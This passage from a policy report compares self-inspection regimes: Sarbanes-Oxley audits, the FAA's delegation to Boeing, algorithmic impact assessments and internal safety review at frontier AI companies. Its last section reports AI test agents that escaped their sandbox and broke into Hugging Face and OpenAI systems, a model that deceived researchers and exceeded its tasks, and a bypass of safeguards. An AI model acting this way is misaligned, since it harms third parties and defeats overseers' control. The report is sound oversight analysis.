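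Larger companies have needed both a managers' assessment and an outside auditor's attestation since late 2004. Smaller companies, with less than $75 million of shares held by outsiders, began the managers' assessment three years later. Regulators kept postponing the outside attestation for them until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. Newly listed companies got a temporary exemption in 2012, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted many more companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Researchers can therefore compare companies that inspect themselves with similar companies whose auditors check the inspection.

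Internal auditors often do much of the testing for the managers' assessment, but the managers who run the controls are responsible for its conclusion, so it is not strictly an internal audit.

### What the outside auditors added

*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) used audit firms' confidential records to see who had found each fault in companies' internal controls. Outside auditors had found about three quarters of the faults that remained unrepaired at the end of the year, mostly by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate faults as less serious than their auditors did. The count leaves out faults that companies' own staff found and repaired in time, so it may understate how many they caught. The difference in ratings is harder to dismiss, because companies and auditors were rating the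 same faults.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated what small companies gained and lost by avoiding attestation between 2007 and 2014. The companies in the sample saved $388 million in audit fees. But some reported that their controls were effective when the controls probably were not. Because these companies didn't fix the weaknesses, they earned about $719 million less than they otherwise would have. Investors didn't know about the problems, so for a time they also overvalued these companies by about $935 million in total.

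On these figures, the exemption cost more than it saved. But the savings are much easier to measure than the losses, because companies report audit fees in their filings, while the number of hidden weaknesses is an estimate.

Kinney and Shepardson (2011) reached a more favourable view of self-assessment in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* When small companies first had to publish their managers' assessments, many more of them disclosed material weaknesses, even though no outside auditor attested to the controls. They suggest that a managers' report combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cheaper way to get this information. However, an outside auditor who finds a large error in the accounts will ask how it got past the controls, so even these companies knew that an outsider might contradict them. An AI developer that assesses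 itself may have no outsider in a position to do so.

### What attestation cost, and what it missed

The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that a company's audit fees rose by a median of 13%, or about $219,000, in the year it lost its exemption. The burden was much heavier at first, when neither companies nor auditors had done the work before. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared small companies that had to comply early with similar ones that could wait. Those that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but on balance compliance reduced their market value.

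*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that companies near the $75 million limit kept themselves small to stay exempt, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. This deterrence was not useful, because it discouraged growth rather than bad accounting. AI laws with thresholds could have the same effect. A developer just below California's limits on computing power or revenue might stay there without making its models any safer.

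Attestation also misses many control weaknesses. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had admitted the weaknesses at the time, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to admit them, as were the clients of large audit firms.

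The law seems to have done little to punish this silence. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no evidence that companies, managers or auditors were more likely to suffer penalties if they had failed to report a weakness. Lawsuits and dismissals were more common after a correction if the company had reported the weakness beforehand, probably because its managers could no longer say they hadn't known. Audit privilege was meant to solve the same problem for polluters, but here it occurred even though the inspection was compulsory and an outsider often checked it.

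Financial auditors have had agreed standards for decades, and false accounts often come to light within a few years. AI auditors have neither advantage yet, so an outside opinion on whether a model's safeguards are adequate would probably be less reliable than one on whether a company requires two signatures for payments. The gap between managers' and auditors' ratings of the same fault still seems likely to appear in AI, because it depends less on accounting than on who faces the consequences of a bad rating.

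### How Boeing's employees came to approve Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner meets safety rules. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so Congress has long allowed it to delegate some of the work to people in the industry.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at companies such as Boeing to work on its behalf, and they reported to the FAA on that work. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA delegates its authority to a unit inside the company. Boeing then chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

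Unlike internal auditors, these engineers could refuse to approve a design. But a refusal would disrupt the schedule of the organisation that paid and promoted them, and they had no separate reporting line to the board.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project progressed. It at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

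### What the inquiries found

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

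The longest inquiry was by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It found that Boeing had held back information that might have led the FAA to look harder at MCAS:

- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. One of the engineers who acted for the FAA agreed.
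- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.
- In 2017, Boeing learned that a warning light for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. It didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

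Money was part of the reason. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the 737 MAX. An honest description of MCAS could have made that training necessary.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated engineers. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of American and foreign aviation officials, likewise found signs of undue pressure. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

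Reviewers outside a company can also have managers who want to keep the company happy. The House report describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the FAA's own engineers after Boeing objected, including one over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and recommended improving it rather than ending it. American airlines had an excellent safety record during the decades in which the FAA delegated much of its work, and the FAA could not easily have hired thousands of engineers as skilled as Boeing's. The 737 MAX is one failure, chosen for study because it was a disaster, so it shows how delegated inspection can break down but not how often it does, or whether government engineers would have caught the fault.

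### What has changed since the crashes

Congress rewrote the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the engineers a company chooses for its unit, and it assigns its own advisers to them. Companies face penalties for interfering with the engineers' work, and they must tell the FAA about systems that could affect safety the way MCAS did. The FAA also has less freedom to delegate the review of new and critical features.

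Boeing reorganised its unit to separate the engineers from the managers of aircraft programmes. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that this had reduced opportunities for interference. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

By then, Boeing had had another serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. The FAA later alleged that, in the months around that accident, a Boeing employee had pressed an engineer in the unit to sign off an aircraft that the engineer had judged not to meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and other violations. That is a trivial sum for Boeing, but the case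 shows that the newer protections had some effect, since the engineer apparently refused and the regulator found out.

The FAA has also used a stronger sanction by taking back work it had delegated to Boeing. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, and used its own inspectors instead. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. Boeing's engineers still act for the FAA under a wider authorisation, which the agency renewed in June 2025 for three years. American regulators can't use this sanction on AI developers because they haven't delegated comparable work to them.

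### Where the three cases agree and where they differ

In all three industries, self-inspection worked better when an outsider could check it, but having an outsider present was not enough. Meat inspectors who were in the plant every day couldn't judge a hazard analysis, auditors passed weak controls, and the FAA didn't know what MCAS could do. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it also matters who pays the outsider. A law that requires external audits of AI developers but gives the auditor only two weeks and a summary to work from may add little to the company's own inspection.

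Another pattern in these cases is that those who report a problem often suffer for it. Companies that had disclosed weak controls faced more lawsuits after their accounts turned out to be wrong, and Boeing's engineers worried about their careers.

The results of self-inspection differ across industries when nobody outside looks closely. The factory evidence is the most encouraging, since requiring companies to plan reduced reported pollution even though Massachusetts, at least, let them ignore their plans. The evidence from company accounts is mixed, and the Boeing evidence covers only what went wrong. The results may depend on whether a company gains by finding the problem. A factory that wastes solvent loses money every day, so its managers are glad to find out. Boeing stood to lose money by finding out, or at least by telling anyone. AI developers are in the factory's position when a fault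 would harm their customers, and in Boeing's when it would harm strangers.

None of these studies measures deterrence directly. The closest evidence comes from Boeing in 2013, when employees expected the FAA to examine a new software function closely. As deterrence theory predicts, they reacted to that prospect years before the aircraft flew, but they changed the software's description and not its design.

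## Have required assessments changed the algorithms organisations use?

Since the late 2010s, several governments have required organisations to assess software that helps decide who gets a visa, a benefit or a job. Most of these systems are much simpler than frontier models, but the duty is similar, because the organisation that wants to use the system usually does the assessment itself or decides whether it needs one. Completing an assessment seems to make people think of more possible harms. There are few documented cases of an assessment changing a system, and in the clearest the assessor was a large customer that could take its business elsewhere.

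### From dams to algorithms

The idea of requiring assessments of algorithms came from environmental impact assessment. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed that public agencies study automated decision systems before using them. An agency would publish a description of each system and its own assessment of the likely harms, let outside researchers examine the system, and take comments from the public. People could challenge an assessment they thought inadequate. Most of the rules that followed kept the self-assessment but required much less outside scrutiny.

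Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is a measurement that stands in for a harm, and that whoever runs the assessment decides what counts as one. Suppose a welfare office assesses software that flags suspicious claims. The office might count the flags that turn out to be wrong, but not the eligible people who stop applying because they fear an accusation. The software could then do a lot of harm and still have a low measured impact.

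In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) note that developers have to do most of the documenting, so they can choose which consequences to record. Reporting to a regulator may not correct this, because the regulator's standards tend to drift towards the developer's priorities. Metcalf and colleagues want the public to be able to contest both the developer's documents and the regulator's judgement, as Americans can when they sue over an environmental study.

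American courts often don't recognise harm done by algorithms. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams based on a facial recognition match. He could sue because he had suffered an injury himself, but he had no legal way to challenge the biased data that such systems learn from.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and federal departments have had to comply since April 2020. A department that wants to automate all or part of a decision about people must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing the system and again before using it. The questions cover the decision, the people it affects, the data and the department's safeguards. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, explain that the form turns the multiple-choice answers into a score, which places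 the system at one of four levels. The level sets the department's duties, including these:

| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
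| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Level II and above, the department must also have an outside expert review the system and must publish at least a summary of the review.

The department's own answers can determine which duties apply. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the form takes 15% off the impact score. A system that scores 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it make final decisions without human involvement. One student who tried the form in Johnson and Heidari's study wanted to see "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". A department could use that information to design a safer system, or to pick answers that lower the score without making the system safer.

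Departments must publish their completed assessments, which is more than most AI laws require. But in spring 2024 the government's website had fewer than 20 of them, while researchers at Western University had counted about 300 uses of automated tools in Canadian government. The Directive doesn't cover all of those uses, because some began before it applied and others don't involve decisions about people. We therefore can't infer from the gap how many departments broke the rules.

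The published forms also don't show whether the questionnaire changed anything. They contain a department's answers about the system it built, but not what it would have built without the questionnaire, and a project dropped early may leave no form. For example, Canada's immigration department uses software that can find routine visitor-visa applicants eligible but leaves every refusal to an officer. The questionnaire probably doesn't explain this cautious design, because the department began testing the software in 2018, before the Directive took effect.

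### Data protection impact assessments in Europe

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways that are likely to put people's rights at high risk, as many profiling systems do. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the project.

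The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish these assessments, so researchers see few of them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya et al., 2024) reviewed 45 studies of privacy assessments in practice, including some from outside Europe. It still found little evidence that the assessments work, and some of the studies contradicted each other.

In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry published an assessment of the version of Microsoft Office that government employees used. It found eight high risks, mostly because the software was sending Microsoft detailed records of what users did without clearly telling them. In response, Microsoft changed the software and its contract with the government, and a follow-up assessment in 2019 found that the changes had dealt with those risks. However, the original assessment came from a customer rather than the developer, and Microsoft stood to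 lose a very large contract.

In Britain, South Wales Police completed its own data protection impact assessment for cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the cameras unlawfully, partly because the assessment had failed to deal properly with the risks to people's rights. The police had met the formal requirement and gone ahead, and the fault came to light only because a member of the public could challenge the assessment in court, an option Metcalf and colleagues recommend. The force later resumed using the technology.

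### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) recounts a case from Hilke Schellmann's book *The Algorithm* in which one such tool marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor must be independent, so the audit is external. But the employer first decides whether its software falls under the law, and nobody else has to approve that internal assessment.

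The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male job applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the law allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.3, although federal discrimination law still applies.

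The law's supporters expected publicity to do the work, with applicants avoiding employers whose tools looked biased and employers switching to fairer ones.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information an applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

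| Employers | Number checked | Audits found | Notices to candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice.

These numbers don't establish how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. DCWP's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software could therefore disagree about whether the law covers it, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing notice doesn't prove a violation either, because the employer may have emailed it to candidates.

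Other explanations would mean the employer is breaking the law. It may never have heard of the law, may be using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

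Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and concluded that industry lobbying had helped narrow the law's definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the companies that sell the tools.

### Why an employer might hide its audit

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. This could make financial sense for an employer, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum fine for failing to comply, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the person suing. Wright and colleagues put that maximum at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as one violation. Like environmental self-audits, the audits this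 law requires produce evidence that others can use against the company.

The published results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began. It didn't reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

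Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and one low figure is enough to count. Employers do sometimes publish unflattering results, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that they hide all the bad ones.

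The favourable results may also be unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, and 28% if they resembled the other applicants. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Some audits used invented applicants, with scores from a random number generator.

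### Did the hiring tools change?

The best evidence would be a tool that treated applicants more equally after its first audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 were followed by one in 2024. Those pairs couldn't show whether the audits had led to changes, because the reports lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether the tool had changed. Some also reused data from the same period as the year before. A ratio could therefore rise because the vendor had fixed the software or because the auditor had used different applicants.

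In one clear case of deterrence, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. The headline of the Columbia News Service article suggests that other employers also avoided the tools. Avoiding them protects New Yorkers from a biased tool but would also deprive them of a fair one, and it doesn't help applicants in other cities.

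Weak enforcement may explain why there isn't more evidence of change. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. It also reports that 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), DCWP had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was picking them up. Applicants would also find it hard to complain about software if they didn't know the employer used it.

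DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. If employers come to expect real inspections, Local Law 144 may have effects it didn't have in its first two years. DLA Piper suggests that employers ask outside lawyers for a privileged review of their existing audits, which could lead them to fix faults but would keep the findings from the public.

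Connecticut drew on New York's law but left out the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell people when an automated tool plays a substantial part in a decision. Courts may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case, so testing may benefit employers as well as carry risks for them.

### What happens to the people who fill in the forms

Johnson and Heidari studied the assessors instead of the systems. In March 2023 they asked 38 students on a university course about AI and society to complete an impact assessment during an 80-minute online class. The students worked in teams of three or four and played the parts of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. Each team assessed one of two imaginary products, a realistic video chatbot for general use or a version that interviewed job candidates. It used one of three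 real forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Students answered the same questions before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI, out of 5 | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts for addressing harm, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

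Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. More of them suggested practical remedies afterwards, such as a way to check whether a recording was real.

These shifts were small and came from a small group, and Johnson and Heidari did not test them for statistical significance. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the product without a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the change.

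The students' new worries matched the forms they had used, which is a more persuasive result. Five students who completed Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody with another form did. Several who used the US government's form, the only one that asked about children, began to worry about them. This supports Metcalf and colleagues' argument that whoever designs an assessment helps decide what counts as an impact. It also means a harm missing from the form may get little attention.

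The study measured only awareness. The products were imaginary, and no team had to delay a launch or explain a lost sale to its managers. The students doubted that the forms would control a company. One objected that organisations got credit on the Canadian form for having a procedure, but could write it themselves with no requirements for its contents. Students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of every form didn't fit, because they couldn't know what people would use it for, and frontier developers would have the same problem.

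People inside companies describe obstacles that can stop awareness from leading to action. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies, where such assessments were not legally required. The obstacles included a culture that put innovation and speed first, a lack of support for doing assessments, and the researchers' relationship with the teams that turn their work into products. A researcher who recognises a danger may have no say in what the product team does about it.

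Even a compulsory assessment may get little effort if the answer has no consequences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their research. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Ashurst and others that found that the statements varied widely in quality. The next year, the conference relaxed the requirement and made the question part of a longer checklist.

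## What does internal review do at frontier AI companies?

In 2026, internal testing led OpenAI to cancel a model and Anthropic to withhold one from the general public. That year, OpenAI staff also noticed that models under test were getting around their restrictions, decided to let the test continue, and learned weeks later that the models had broken into another company's systems. Frontier developers can evidently find serious problems themselves, but the response is largely up to executives, who are also responsible for releasing products.

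### Who reviews a model, and who can overrule the reviewers

At OpenAI, the staff who test a model send their results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are strong enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee can accept or reject it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members.

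The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained assurances that the committee could halt a release. On paper, the board or its committee can overrule a chief executive who overrules the advisers, provided the committee hears about the disagreement.

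Anthropic's 2025 policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. In late 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. An internal auditor could not also help run the research, as Kaplan does, though he presumably understands the models as well as anyone. The EU's Code of Practice advises against giving even the second-line monitoring job to an executive who helps run research.

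Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve a plan when a model reaches an early-warning level for a dangerous capability. At Meta, a leadership team considers the risk assessment and then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. xAI said in its 2025 framework that it intended to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), an expert panel compared these arrangements. The table shows the companies' 2025 frameworks alongside some of the panel's requests.

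| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | What the panel asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, after comments from internal teams | That officer and the chief executive | Restore the weakened promise to pause; use measurable thresholds |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | End leaders' power to override the group; assess the risks of internal use beforehand |
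| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Unclear who could halt a release without executives' agreement | Clear authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit |
| Meta | Staff and, where appropriate, outside experts | A leadership team | A way of auditing the safety framework; better protection for whistleblowers |
| xAI | "Risk owners" | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision | A substantial safety team; thresholds that bind |

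The panel asked OpenAI to assess a model before its own staff used it widely "rather than after", and of the panel's requests, this one mattered most for what followed.

None of these reviewers is an internal auditor in the strict sense. They write or apply the safety rules, so an audit would have to examine their work. Google's parent company and Meta are both publicly traded and have internal auditors, yet the panel still asked for audits of both companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic has committed to external audits. The in-house teams that all five companies promised under the White House accord could become the first internal audit functions for these risks, if the companies keep them separate from the staff who run the controls.

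### How the AI Safety Index grades them

The Index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. These are the grades most relevant to internal review:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
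| xAI | F | D- | D | F |

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and answers to a company survey, which all of these companies except xAI returned. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

The panel found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

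The grades are a better guide to what companies disclose than to what their reviewers achieve. The institute concedes that it can't verify the companies' claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The governance grade depends on legal structure and whistleblowing, and a company could do well on both while its executives ignored every finding its reviewers made. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence for now.

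When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI led the nine companies in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Six weeks later, the public learned that models OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-known case of a developer restricting a model because of its own findings. The model could discover and exploit previously unknown software flaws. According to the institute's report, these numbered in the thousands, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, then called Claude Mythos Preview, through a cybersecurity coalition, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to everyone.

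The restriction cost Anthropic sales, at least for a time. But this caution was also good publicity, because it showed the world that the company had built something extraordinary. A developer gets no such benefit from announcing that its reviewers found an embarrassing fault, such as a model that lies to customers.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the model with stronger safeguards. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product, called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the US Commerce Department still imposed export controls on 12 June, which in effect forced Anthropic to switch off both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all customers. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly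 told officials how a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's own reviewers had recognised how dangerous the underlying model was, but they had either missed the weakness in the safeguards or thought it tolerable. The company changed its judgement only after an outsider's report and a government order. It then strengthened the filters, agreed to look actively for security risks, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.

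In OpenAI's clearest case, the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

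In this case, internal findings stopped a commercially important release, so the review is hard to dismiss as a formality. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, when several state attorneys general were already asking about its testing. A second scandal would have hurt the company far more than cancelling a product. The same test results might have led to a different decision in the spring.

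OpenAI had already paused some of the work on the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in August because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent, then released it in September. The delay was short, but the resulting changes in how OpenAI tests models may outlast any one release.

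In all these cases, the company had already trained the model when it decided to restrict, delay or cancel it. The cases are evidence that findings can change a release, but they don't show whether engineers trained the model differently because they expected a review, which deterrence would require. OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack is evidence against deterrence, since it found that training may have encouraged some of the behaviour that led to the attack.

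### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, reached some internal data and copied four private collections of code. The agents were apparently trying to complete their assigned tests, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

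OpenAI published a technical report in August, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Together with Coleman's account, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about similar activity; on-call staff investigate and decide not to stop the test |
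| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's agents break into part of OpenAI's own systems, where they can read 956 stored secrets |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

OpenAI's monitoring let people see the problem twice, the first time well over a month before the attack became public, but the company failed in deciding how to respond. In the report, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The signals were less clear at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, and the staff on call may have seen many odd things that came to nothing. Still, an agent that reaches the internet without permission has already broken the main restriction that the test environment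 was meant to enforce.

The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly on 9 July, was also involved. A review that began when a company prepared a product for customers would not have covered the research model.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no further security measures.

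The newspaper saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than a later recollection. The warning was also specific, since it concerned the monitoring of models during tests, and the attack arose from a test. We don't know how many other warnings the executives received that spring, or whether the measures the employees wanted would have contained the agents. Still, the executives' answer matches what Schuett feared about auditors and launch dates, because the schedule was enough reason to carry on without having to deny the risk.

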